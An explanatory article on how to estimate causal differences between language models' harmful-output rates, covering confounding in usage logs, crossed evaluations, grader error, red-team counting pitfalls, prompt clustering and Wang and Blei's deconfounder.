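# Can a latent-factor method recover a language model's causal effect on harmful outputs?

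## What it means to estimate a model's effect on harmful outputs

A language model generates text in reply to a prompt. Some replies are harmful, such as those that encourage self-harm or help someone commit a crime. Developers, buyers and regulators therefore compare models by their harmful-output rate, which is the share of a model's responses to a stated population of prompts that a stated grader marks as harmful.

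Acting on such a comparison requires a causal answer. A company considering replacing model B with model A needs to know how the rate of harmful outputs would change if its users sent the same prompts and only the model changed. Records of past use can mislead because users often choose the model themselves, and people with hazardous questions may choose differently from others. Statisticians have a standard correction for this if the records identify the hazardous prompts. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a substitute for that information. The deconfounder, which Wang and Blei (2018) introduced in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, is a method for building one from the way many recorded variables occur together.

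### Graders, harm categories and prompt sets

A harmful-output rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as harm, who judges it and which prompts the model was given. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that specifies all three. The non-profit consortium MLCommons runs the benchmark, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes it in a survey of current safety benchmarks.

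AILuminate divides harm into 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm, each with a written rule. A response about self-harm may describe the subject or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. Contractors wrote the 12,000 official prompts for the benchmark, 1,000 per category, so none comes from a real user's conversation. A group of language models jointly labels each response as violating or not. MLCommons tuned this group on responses that three human raters had each labelled, using the majority label. The score is the fraction of all responses labelled as violating.

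The grader judges the response, not the prompt, and the two can differ greatly in how harmful they are. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports harm labels for both sides of the same exchanges. Of 329 prompts labeled harmful in the hate category, 24 (about 7%) got a response that was also labeled hateful. For self-harm, it was 12 of 106 (about 11%). With so few harmful responses, the gap between 7% and 11% could easily be chance. A prompt's category is some evidence of how dangerous the exchange is, but most harmful prompts in that sample still got a safe answer.

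The choice of prompts can change the measured rate of harmful outputs by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, includes an evaluation built from conversations on which earlier models had done badly, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI separately used ordinary ChatGPT conversations to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment rate at about 8.6 per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for its own set of hard prompts. Both kinds of rate are valid, but they cover different populations, so comparing one model's rate on hard prompts with another's rate on ordinary traffic does not show how the models differ.

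### The quantity to estimate

For prompt $i$ in the population of interest, $Y_i(A)$ is 1 if the grader would mark model A's response as harmful and 0 if not. $Y_i(B)$ is defined the same way for model B. Statisticians call these values potential outcomes. Every prompt has both, but if only one model answered it, the record contains only that model's outcome. Wang and Blei give the example of how much money *Star Wars* would have made with Robert Redford in Harrison Ford's part, a potential outcome that nobody will ever observe.

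The effect of the model is the difference between the two averages:

$$\tau = E[Y(A)] - E[Y(B)]$$

Here $E$ is the average over every prompt in the population. A negative $\tau$ means that A would produce fewer harmful outputs than B on the same prompts. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines the average for a single model in the same way and calls it the marginal model value, meaning how well the model would do if the whole target population used it. The effect $\tau$ is A's value minus B's. Models' replies are usually somewhat random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. The definition still holds, because $Y_i(A)$ can stand for a single draw, and averaging over many prompts evens out the randomness.

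The definition requires "model A answers the prompt" to have one definite meaning. *Causal Inference Book Part I* (2019), a glossary to a textbook, calls this requirement consistency. Evaluations of language models can easily violate it. OpenAI runs its hard-prompt evaluations with system-level safeguards switched off, while Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through developers' interfaces, which may add safeguards. The same network with and without a filter in front of it counts as two models for this purpose, and an evaluator should say which one the estimate concerns.

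### Two models and a misleading log

Suppose prompts come in two kinds, ordinary and risky. On ordinary prompts, model A gives a harmful response 1% of the time and model B 2%. On risky prompts, A does so 20% of the time and B 30%. So A is less harmful on both kinds.

Now suppose an evaluator has only a usage log of prompts and outputs, where users or a routing rule chose which model answered each prompt. Each model answered 10,000 prompts. Half of A's prompts were risky, compared with a tenth of B's, perhaps because people with delicate questions had heard that A handles them well.

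| | Risky prompts | Harmful | Ordinary prompts | Harmful | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 10.5% |
| Model B | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 4.8% |

The log contains 6,000 risky prompts out of 20,000, or 30%. If each model had answered that mix, A's harmful-output rate would have been 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% and B's would have been 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%. The effect $\tau$ is therefore −3.7 percentage points. The raw comparison gives +5.7 points, since A's rate in the last column is more than twice B's.

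The reversal is due entirely to the potential outcomes missing from the log. A would have produced harmful outputs 2.9% of the time on the prompts that went to B, and B would have done so 16% of the time on the prompts that went to A.

| | On the prompts A received | On the prompts B received | On all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10.5% (in the log) | 2.9% (never seen) | 6.7% |
| Model B | 16.0% (never seen) | 4.8% (in the log) | 10.4% |

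The two logged cells are on a diagonal, but the raw comparison treats them as if they were in the same column. Jin and Syrgkanis describe the general problem similarly, saying that raw log comparisons mix self-selected groups of users when the evaluator wants a single target population.

The effect also depends on the population of prompts. In the example, if a share $p$ of the prompts is risky, then $\tau = -1 - 9p$ in percentage points, which is −1.9 on B's logged prompts and −5.5 on A's. The effect is negative for any $p$ because A has a lower rate of harmful outputs on both kinds of prompt. But if B's rate on ordinary prompts were 0.5% instead of 2%, A would be the more harmful model wherever fewer than about 5% of prompts were risky. Two evaluators with different users in mind could then reach opposite conclusions, even with faultless data.

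Grader error is a separate problem, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it the largest source of error in their own scores. They designed their grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless responses. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and catches 95% of harmful ones, true rates of 6.7% and 10.4% would be measured as 11.0% and 14.4%. The gap shrinks slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.3, and the order stays the same. But this holds only if the grader makes its mistakes equally often on both models' responses. A grader that makes more mistakes on one model's style could reverse the order, and nothing an evaluator does about the prompts would correct this.

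### Confounding and adjustment

In the example, riskiness is a confounder: something that influences both which model receives a prompt and whether the output is harmful. Write $M$ for the model that received the prompt. Confounding then means that the average in the log differs from the average the evaluator wants:

$$E[Y \mid M = A] \neq E[Y(A)]$$

The left side is A's rate on the prompts it received (10.5%), and the right side is its rate on all the prompts (6.7%).

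The error arises because the models received different shares of risky prompts and risky prompts are more likely to end in harm. If either were not the case, the error would be zero. A's rate is 19 points higher on risky prompts than on ordinary ones, and its share of risky prompts is 20 points above the common mix, so its raw rate is 0.20 × 19 = 3.8 points too high. B's rate is 28 points higher on risky prompts, and its share is 20 points below the common mix, so its raw rate is 0.20 × 28 = 5.6 points too low. These errors add up to 9.4 points, which is the full difference between −3.7 and +5.7.

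Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, use "confounding" only when the evaluator knows the common cause and could in principle control for it. When the common cause is unknown, they use "spurious correlation". Wang and Blei, like most statisticians, speak of confounders in both cases. Leeb and colleagues also discuss Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when the data are split into groups, as in the table above. In their account, the paradox goes away once one states the causal assumptions. An evaluator cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether to trust the split figures or the pooled ones. Here the split figures are right because the riskiness of a prompt came before the choice of model and influenced it.

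If the log has a column $R$ that marks each prompt as risky or ordinary, the evaluator can adjust:

$$E[Y(A)] = \sum_r P(R = r)\, E[Y \mid M = A, R = r]$$

This means averaging A's rates for each kind of prompt, weighted by the population's mix of prompts instead of A's own. This calculation gave the 6.7% for A, and it gives 10.4% for B. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) covers it under the heading of standardization.

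Adjustment gives the right answer on two conditions. One is that the recorded variables capture all the confounding, which statisticians write as

$$M \perp Y(a) \mid R \quad \text{for } a = A, B$$

and call ignorability. For the example it says that, among risky prompts, those that went to A were no more likely to draw harm from a given model than those that went to B, and likewise among ordinary prompts. If A's users sent the worst of the risky prompts, the condition fails, and the adjusted figure is still off. Wang and Blei stress that no one can test it from the data, since it concerns potential outcomes that the log does not contain.

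The other condition is overlap: every kind of prompt in the population must have some chance of going to each model.

$$0 < P(M = A \mid R = r) < 1 \quad \text{for every } r$$

If a routing rule had sent all risky prompts to A, the log would contain no evidence about B on risky prompts. B's rate over the common mix could be anything from 1.4%, if it never failed on them, to 31.4%, if it always did, and $\tau$ could be anything from −24.7 to +5.3 points. Even when overlap holds, there may be too few prompts for a useful estimate. If B had answered only ten risky prompts and failed on three, the estimate of its 30% rate would have a standard error of about 14 points, which is still larger than the effect after weighting.

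An effect is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. When the log includes $R$, and ignorability and overlap hold, the effect in the example is identified, and its value is −3.7 points. Identification comes before questions of sample size or estimation technique.

Some recorded variables make the estimate worse if the evaluator adjusts for them. Leeb and colleagues point out that controlling for a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome, is wrong when estimating the total effect. A label that a moderator attached after reading the whole exchange poses this problem because it partly reflects what the model said. In a long conversation, the user's later prompts do too, because they respond to the model's earlier answers. The evaluator can safely adjust for a variable whose value was fixed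 before the model produced anything.

### When nobody recorded the risk

Without the column $R$, the evaluator sees only that each model received half the prompts and that the raw rates were 10.5% for A and 4.8% for B. The situation described above produces these figures, with a true effect of −3.7 points. They would also arise if all prompts were equally risky, users chose between the models at random, and A really were more harmful by 5.7 points. The effect is not identified, because the log looks the same in both cases. Even a hundred million rows would only measure the two rates more precisely, and the evaluator still couldn't tell which situation produced them.

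Usage logs do often record other features of each prompt, such as its length, language and topic label, and perhaps dozens more. If risky prompts tend to share many of these features, the features will be correlated with one another, and the correlations will carry information about the unrecorded risk. The deconfounder estimates a hidden variable that accounts for the correlations, then adjusts for it as if it were the confounder. Wang and Blei promise that an evaluator can build a good statistical model of the correlated variables, and check it, instead of searching for missing confounders with no way to check that the search is complete. They still have to assume that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and only one of the correlated variables, which they consider a weaker assumption than having no hidden confounders at all.

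Other statisticians doubted early on that this was enough. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) welcomes the method for opening a new line of research, but argues that it cannot identify effects without further restrictions, and that the ones Wang and Blei consider may severely limit where it applies. Without further restrictions, an evaluator could have the two-model log, a rich set of prompt features and a well-fitting model of those features, and still be unable to choose between −3.7 and +5.7.

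## Which evaluation data are confounded by prompt difficulty and topic

Many evaluations don't require this choice between −3.7 and +5.7, because confounding arises only if a prompt's topic or its difficulty (how likely it is to draw a harmful output) could have influenced which model answered it. An evaluator can usually determine this before fitting anything by checking how each model came to answer its prompts.

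### Crossed evaluations

In a crossed evaluation every model answers the same prompts, so nothing about a prompt can influence which model gets it. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model $m$ on prompt $i$ as

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's contribution, $\delta_i$ is the prompt's and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is noise. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same prompt gives

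$$s_{i,A} - s_{i,B} = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma_{i,A} - \gamma_{i,B}$$

The difficulty $\delta_i$ has cancelled, whether or not anyone measured it.

This formula assumes that a hard prompt raises every model's score by the same amount. The two-model example breaks that assumption, since risk adds 19 points to A's rate and 28 to B's. Fortunately the result doesn't depend on it. Let $h_m(u)$ be model $m$'s harmful-output rate on prompts of difficulty $u$, and let $F$ be the distribution of difficulty in the test. The expected difference between the models is then

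$$\int h_A\,dF - \int h_B\,dF = \int (h_A - h_B)\,dF$$

which is the effect of the model on the population that the test represents. With the example's mix of prompts, it is the true −3.7 points. The evaluator gets this figure without knowing which prompts are risky, because both averages use the same $F$.

If the models answer prompts with different distributions $F_A$ and $F_B$, an extra term appears:

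$$\int h_A\,dF_A - \int h_B\,dF_B = \int (h_A - h_B)\,dF_B + \int h_A\,(dF_A - dF_B)$$

The last integral is the confounding, which is how much higher A's rate is on A's prompts than it would be on B's. In the usage log from the example, the effect on B's prompts is −1.9 points and the confounding is +7.6, which add up to the misleading +5.7.

Using the same prompts for both models also reduces noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of the difference falls by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a prompt and $n$ is the number of prompts. The reduction is large when the same prompts are hard for both models. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two models in the example falls from 1.25 points to 1.15.

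### Different prompts for different models

Two models can answer different prompts without confounding if the prompts are assigned at random. Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference between two reported scores even if the reports used different random subsets of the questions. The distributions $F_A$ and $F_B$ then match on average, and the comparison loses only the extra precision that pairing would provide.

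When each developer picks its own test prompts, the prompt distributions may not match. For example, OpenAI has a set of conversations on which its earlier models did badly, and another developer using the same method would collect the failures of its own earlier models. The confounding term could then be positive or negative and of any size, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not shrink it.

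In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs, often by adapting their prompts to the model under attack. The prompts in a usage log exist before anyone picks a model, whereas an adaptive attacker starts with the model and searches for prompts that break it. The difficulty of the final prompts is therefore partly a result of the model's weaknesses. This makes difficulty a mediator, so adjusting for it would remove some of what red-teaming is meant to measure.

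Such an exercise can still support a fair comparison of a different quantity, how often each model produces harm under a given attack, provided the attackers have the same starting requests, skills, tools and number of tries against each model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries matters. It discusses a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 sampled responses per request, counting a success if any of them worked, and gave the other method a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In the paper's own experiment, sampling 50 responses to each unmodified request at a very random setting was enough to "break" Llama 2 7B Chat on 83% of requests.

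The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. If a red team tries each risky prompt five times independently on model A and once on model B, A fails at least once on 67% of the prompts and B fails on 30%, even though A is less likely to fail on any single try.

Running the same attack prompts on both models restores the crossed design, but the source of the prompts still matters. If attackers developed them against A, the test compares the models on prompts that break A. Difficulty cancels as before, and the answer is correct for that population of prompts. But that population puts A at a disadvantage, and few evaluators would choose it on purpose.

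### Usage logs and users' verdicts

In a usage log, prompt difficulty can almost always affect which model answered. Users may choose a model for its reputation on delicate subjects, as in the example, or an automatic router may assign one. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, so the larger model looks worse in the log than it is.

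Some routers choose a model based on how risky the prompt looks. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automatic checks on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a check flags a hazardous cybersecurity request to either model, the system by default re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore loses hazardous cybersecurity prompts and gains hazardous biology prompts, so a raw comparison could make it look safer than it is on cybersecurity and less safe than it is on biology. OpenAI also says it may use safer or less capable models for prompts that look unsafe.

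Routing rules also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches away from Fable 5 by about 85%, so a log that spans the update mixes two rules. It may also matter which model name the log contains. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints from researchers, Anthropic had made Fable 5's safeguards visible for requests about developing frontier language models. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. An evaluator needs a record of the model that answered, which may not be the one the user selected.

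Another problem arises if users supply the harm labels, for example through a "report" button. Jin and Syrgkanis build their analysis around this case, in which the same user trait can influence both the choice of model and the verdict on its output. Suppose the two models in the example received identical prompts, but A's users reported 60% of harmful outputs and B's users only 30%. The true rates of 6.7% and 10.4% would then appear as 4.0% and 3.1%, making the safer model look worse. Correcting for prompt difficulty would not remove this error, because difficulty did not cause it.

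### Errors that remain when every model answers every prompt

Even without confounding, a crossed evaluation can give a wrong answer if its prompts are a poor sample of the population of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that earlier researchers had written from providers' usage policies. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two. If two models were both given these prompts, the comparison would estimate the difference between them for the wrong population of prompts.

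A grader can also favour one model even if it is equally accurate overall on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful outputs half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates of harmful output are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. In a real case they cite, two graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

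Test settings are another source of error. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on the causal structure of evaluations, reports that choices such as question format and answer length can change a model's accuracy by up to 70%. If the two models were tested under different settings, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the settings.

Finally, prompts within a test are often correlated, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If the 300 risky prompts in a test of 1,000 were ten requests, each worded thirty ways, the evidence about risky prompts would be closer to ten observations than to 300. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation among prompts in the same group. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error of a model's score was about three times the ordinary one. When two models are compared, the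 relevant correlation is that of the difference between their scores within a group, since any effect shared equally by both models cancels out.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on the same 1,497 general knowledge and reasoning questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

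### A correction for similar prompts

Miller's formula requires the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text and apply the method to tests of adversarial robustness.

They first convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then merges nearby prompts into $S$ clusters. Since the right number of clusters is unknown, $S$ has a prior distribution, centred on about half the number of prompts, which the data then update. All prompts in cluster $k$ share one probability $p_k$ that the attack succeeds. If the evaluator runs each prompt $m$ times, the number of successes on prompt $i$ follows

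$$x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_k), \qquad p_k \sim \text{Beta}(1,1)$$

where the Beta(1,1) prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The model's overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} p_k$$

A cluster of twenty near-copies therefore counts as much as a single unusual prompt.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source security scanner, with 36 to 64 prompts each. They ran every prompt 25 times on two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The clustered model's average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of simpler methods. Its log predictive density, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit, was 20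 to 450 units higher.

The correction made the biggest difference to the comparison on attacks that try to make a model print terminal control codes:

| Success rate of the attacks | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each prompt | 0.31 (0.22–0.40) | 0.21 (0.13–0.28) | +0.10 |
| Equal weight for each inferred cluster | 0.26 (0.24–0.28) | 0.24 (0.24–0.24) | +0.02 |
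| Equal weight for each human-labelled cluster | 0.20 (0.20–0.20) | 0.23 (0.23–0.24) | −0.03 |

An apparent gap of ten points nearly disappears with the inferred clusters, and the order reverses with human-labelled ones. On the other three sets, the inferred clusters change the gap by at most two points.

Much of this correction is a change in the population being averaged over, rather than an adjustment for uncertainty. Weighting clusters equally gives an average over types of attack, while weighting prompts equally gives an average over the prompts in the file. An evaluator who knows how common each type is in real use should weight by that. The narrow intervals describe the average over the clusters in this test and do not allow for attack types that the test left out. Both models answered every prompt, so there was no confounding for the method to remove.

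### When the full text leaves nothing hidden

Usage logs look like the hopeless case, but some of them contain more than the example assumed. Suppose a model answers a single message, the log holds the complete text that the model received, and the grader gets only that text and the output. Call the text $X$. The output and the grade are then

$$O_m = g_m(X, \varepsilon), \qquad Y(m) = J(X, O_m, \eta)$$

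where $g_m$ is the model, $J$ is the grader, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are the randomness in generating and grading. Once $X$ is fixed, only $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ can still vary, and neither depends on who chose the model or why. It follows that

$$M \perp Y(m) \mid X$$

which is the ignorability condition, with the text in place of the missing column $R$. Difficulty is the probability that $Y(m) = 1$ given $X$, so it is a function of the text. So is topic. They are unmeasured only in the sense that nobody has yet computed them.

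A novelist and a person in crisis might type exactly the same sentence about an overdose. Their different intentions may lead them to use different models, but a given model is equally likely to give either of them a harmful reply, because it receives only the sentence. Intention can affect the label only by changing the words of the prompt, which are in the log.

Most research with text has to assume that this condition holds. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019), for example, assumes that the text contains all the confounding. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) adjusts for doctors' notes when estimating a treatment's effect, but a doctor also sees the patient and may act on something that isn't in the notes. With a language model, the condition follows from how the system works, provided that the log is complete. Jin and Syrgkanis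 make closely related assumptions for their method, namely that the recorded context includes every input that affects the model and that each exchange is a single round with no memory of others.

Almost every prompt is unique, so the log rarely contains both models' answers to the same prompt, and the evaluator has to pool prompts that are similar in relevant ways. One method weights each harmful output by one over the probability that its prompt would go to the model that answered it. In the example, a risky prompt goes to A with probability 5/6 and an ordinary one with probability 5/14. A's 1,000 harmful outputs on risky prompts therefore count 1.2 times each, and its 50 on ordinary prompts count 2.8 times each. The weighted total is 1,340 out of 20,000, which gives the correct rate of 6.7%.

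Estimating these probabilities from thousands of words is much less stable. Some phrases will, by chance, occur only in prompts that went to A, which pushes the estimated probability of going to A towards 1 for prompts containing them. If B gave a harmful answer to a prompt with an estimated 1% chance of going to B, that answer would be weighted as 100 answers and raise B's estimated rate by half a percentage point.

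Zhang and Cai demonstrate the problem in a simulation where a single hidden variable determines the treatment and overlap holds by construction. When they estimated the treatment probabilities from many sparse proxies for that variable, the share of estimates near 0 or 1 grew with the number of proxies. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding variables usually makes ignorability more plausible and overlap less plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues proved in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017) that if overlap holds with a fixed margin, the difference in means between the two groups, averaged across all variables, must become very small as the number of variables grows.

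The usual remedy is to reduce the text to the parts that predict both the choice of model and the outcome. In the example, labelling each prompt as risky or ordinary from its text would be enough. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) trains a representation for a harder problem, in which the cause is itself a property of the text, such as politeness. Zhang and Cai select a small set of words, then test whether the unexplained parts of treatment and outcome are still related. If they are, the selection has left out something important. Finding no relation doesn't prove that the selection is complete, and the test suits continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no labels.

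No representation can fix a true lack of overlap, as when a safety check always sends a certain kind of request away from Opus 5.5. The log cannot support a comparison on those prompts because the text perfectly predicts which model answers. A rule change can provide some overlap, as with biology questions that Fable 5 passed on in July but answered after the August update, as long as nothing else relevant changed. An evaluator with the full text may also be able to avoid the problem entirely by replaying the prompts on the other model.

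### Where the full-text argument fails

Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough to remove confounding. The answer depends on which confounders are missing from the log.

The most common gap in the logs is missing inputs. A company that builds an app on a language model usually adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that users never see. A children's education service might combine strict instructions with a cheap model. If the log omits the instructions, an analysis would attribute their effect to the model. Omitting memory from earlier conversations, attached files or search results causes the same problem. Anthropic's safety checks read all of these inputs, so the inputs can influence both the routing and the reply. Anthropic also says that it is factoring signals of an account's trustworthiness into these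 checks. These signals would not bias the comparison if they never reach the model, because they could then affect the output only through the choice of model.

The argument also fails for conversations with several turns, because the later prompts depend partly on the model's earlier replies. An evaluator cannot safely adjust for those prompts, but ignoring the later turns would miss harm that builds up slowly. Automatic switching complicates this further, because after a flagged request Anthropic's system stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to opening messages, but this answers a narrower question.

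When users judge the harm themselves, their traits affect the label directly, so two users can label the same text differently. Jin and Syrgkanis show that adjusting for both the prompt and the output does not remove this bias. If the log still contains the outputs, an independent grader can relabel them, at least for harms visible in the text.

The last exception is the one where an evaluator might use the deconfounder. To protect privacy, a company may delete the prompt text and keep only features such as length, language and topic label. These features don't determine a prompt's difficulty, which depends on the full text. A parent asking about a safe dose for a child and someone asking about a lethal dose can produce identical features. Difficulty is then a hidden confounder again, and the evaluator has only the correlations among the features to work with.

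### Choosing a first step

| Data | Can difficulty affect which model gets the prompt? | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed evaluation | No | Compare paired differences; check the prompt set, clusters, settings and grader |
| Random subsets of one pool | No | Compare the averages and accept more noise |
| Each developer's own prompts | Yes | Run both models on one set |
| Red-teaming adapted to each model | The model affects the prompt instead | Equalise starting requests, attackers and tries |
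| Log with complete input, one turn, independent grader | Yes, but only through recorded text | Adjust for the text and check overlap, or replay the prompts |
| Log of longer conversations | Yes, and earlier outputs shape later prompts | Restrict the comparison to opening messages |
| Log with users' own verdicts | Yes, and users' traits also affect the label | Grade the stored outputs again |
| Log with missing inputs, or features only | Yes, partly through something unrecorded | Recover the text if possible; otherwise the estimate needs further assumptions |

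## How the deconfounder works, step by step

When a log contains only prompt features, the deconfounder is one way to infer the hidden difficulty from them. The examples in the original paper come from film and genetics.

In Wang and Blei's main example, a producer has a list of films with their casts and revenues, and wants to know how much each actor adds to revenue. Genre affects both the cast and the revenue, so it is a confounder, like riskiness in the two-model log. Suppose a fifth of the films are action films, and one actor appears in 10% of the action films and 1% of the others.

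Even if nobody recorded genre, the casts provide information about it. If a second actor appears in action films and in other films at the same rates as the first, the two appear together in about 0.21% of films, compared with 0.08% by chance. Among action films, or among the others, they appear together no more often than chance predicts. A variable that explains which actors appear together can therefore serve as an approximate substitute for genre.

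Geneticists already used this idea to find which of perhaps 100,000 genetic variants affect a trait such as height. This is hard because people with shared ancestry have many variants in common and may also differ from others in height for reasons unrelated to those variants. One standard remedy, which Wang and Blei trace to a 2006 paper by Price and colleagues, is to compute the principal components of the genetic data, the few weighted sums of variants that account for most of the variation between people. The geneticist then estimates each variant's effect from the variation that the components don't explain. Wang and Blei treat this as a special case of the deconfounder.

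### The algorithm

The data consist of units, such as films or people. Unit $i$ has $m$ causes $a_i = (a_{i1}, \dots, a_{im})$ and an outcome $y_i$. In the film data, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if actor $j$ appears in film $i$ and 0 otherwise.

The analyst begins by choosing a factor model, in which a few hidden variables $Z_i$ explain why the causes are correlated. A simple one is probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which suits causes measured on a continuous scale:

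$$Z_{ik} \sim N(0, \lambda^2), \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$
$$A_{ij} \mid Z_i \sim N(z_i^\top \theta_j,\ \sigma^2), \quad j = 1, \dots, m$$

Each unit has $K$ hidden numbers. The vector $\theta_j$ describes how strongly cause $j$ depends on each of them, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the remaining noise, which is independent across causes. Wang and Blei also use Poisson factorisation, which suits counts, and deep exponential families, which stack several layers of hidden variables like a neural network.

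The analyst fits this model only to the causes. Wang and Blei leave out the outcome because a hidden variable fitted to both might pick up a mediator.

Next comes the predictive check. For each unit the analyst hides some randomly chosen causes, fits the model to the rest, and uses the visible causes to infer a distribution for $Z_i$. The model then simulates values for the hidden causes. To compare the simulated values with the real ones, the analyst computes how probable each set is under the model:

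$$t(a_{i,\text{held}}) = E\left[\log p(a_{i,\text{held}} \mid Z_i) \mid a_{i,\text{obs}}\right]$$

The predictive score is the share of simulations that look less probable than the real values:

$$\text{score} = P\left(t(a^{\text{sim}}_{i,\text{held}}) < t(a_{i,\text{held}})\right)$$

Ideally the score is about 0.5, which means the real data look like typical output of the model. A score near zero means the real values look far less plausible than the model's own simulations, so the model has missed some structure. Wang and Blei accept scores above 0.1, though they call this threshold subjective. On the film data, a Gaussian mixture model scored below 0.01 and failed. Probabilistic PCA scored 0.12, Poisson factorisation 0.14 and a deep exponential family 0.15, so all three passed, but with scores much closer to 0.1 than to 0.5. If several models pass, Wang and Blei recommend the one with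 the least capacity, because more flexible models tend to give noisier estimates.

Once a model has passed, the analyst computes the substitute confounder for each unit, which is the expected value of its hidden variables given its causes:

$$\hat z_i = E[Z_i \mid A_i = a_i]$$

In probabilistic PCA with one hidden variable, this is a weighted sum of the causes:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{\lambda^2 \sum_j \theta_j a_{ij}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2 \sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

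The analyst then fits an outcome model to the causes and the substitute together. The linear version is

$$f(a, z) = \beta_0 + \beta^\top a + \gamma^\top z$$

where $\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of raising cause $j$ by one unit and $\gamma$ is meant to absorb the confounding. Without the term in $z$, this would be the naive regression. Wang and Blei often replace $z$ with the "reconstructed causes" $\hat a(z)$, the values that the factor model would predict for the causes given $z$. They advise checking the outcome model on held-out data too.

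Finally, the analyst averages over the units:

$$E[Y(a)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n f(a, \hat z_i)$$

This is the same standardisation that gave 6.7% and 10.4% for the two language models, with $\hat z_i$ replacing the column that marked prompts as risky. The effect of changing the causes from $a$ to $a'$ is the difference between two such averages, which in the linear model is $\beta^\top(a' - a)$. Since $\hat z_i$ is an estimate, Wang and Blei suggest drawing several values of $Z_i$ from its inferred distribution, refitting the outcome model for each and pooling the results. The spread of the pooled results then reflects uncertainty about both the confounder and the regression.

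### Why the factor should capture the confounder

The method rests on an argument about independence. Suppose the analyst has found a variable $Z$ that removes all correlation among the causes:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_m \mid z) = \prod_{j=1}^m p(a_j \mid z)$$

Suppose a hidden variable $U$ affects the outcome and at least two of the causes, and $Z$ has not captured it. Then $U$ still varies among units with the same $Z$, which makes those causes correlated given $Z$. This contradicts the equation, so $Z$ must have captured every confounder that affects more than one cause.

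This argument is attractive because the analyst doesn't need to know what $U$ is or how it affects the outcome. In the film data, one set of hidden variables could stand in for genre, budget and release season without anyone listing them. $Z$ need not resemble any real quantity, as long as it accounts for the correlations.

The argument doesn't cover single-cause confounders. Suppose one star, and no other actor in the data, takes roles only in heavily marketed films. Marketing affects one cause and the revenue but creates no correlation between actors, so a factor model could fit perfectly without capturing it.

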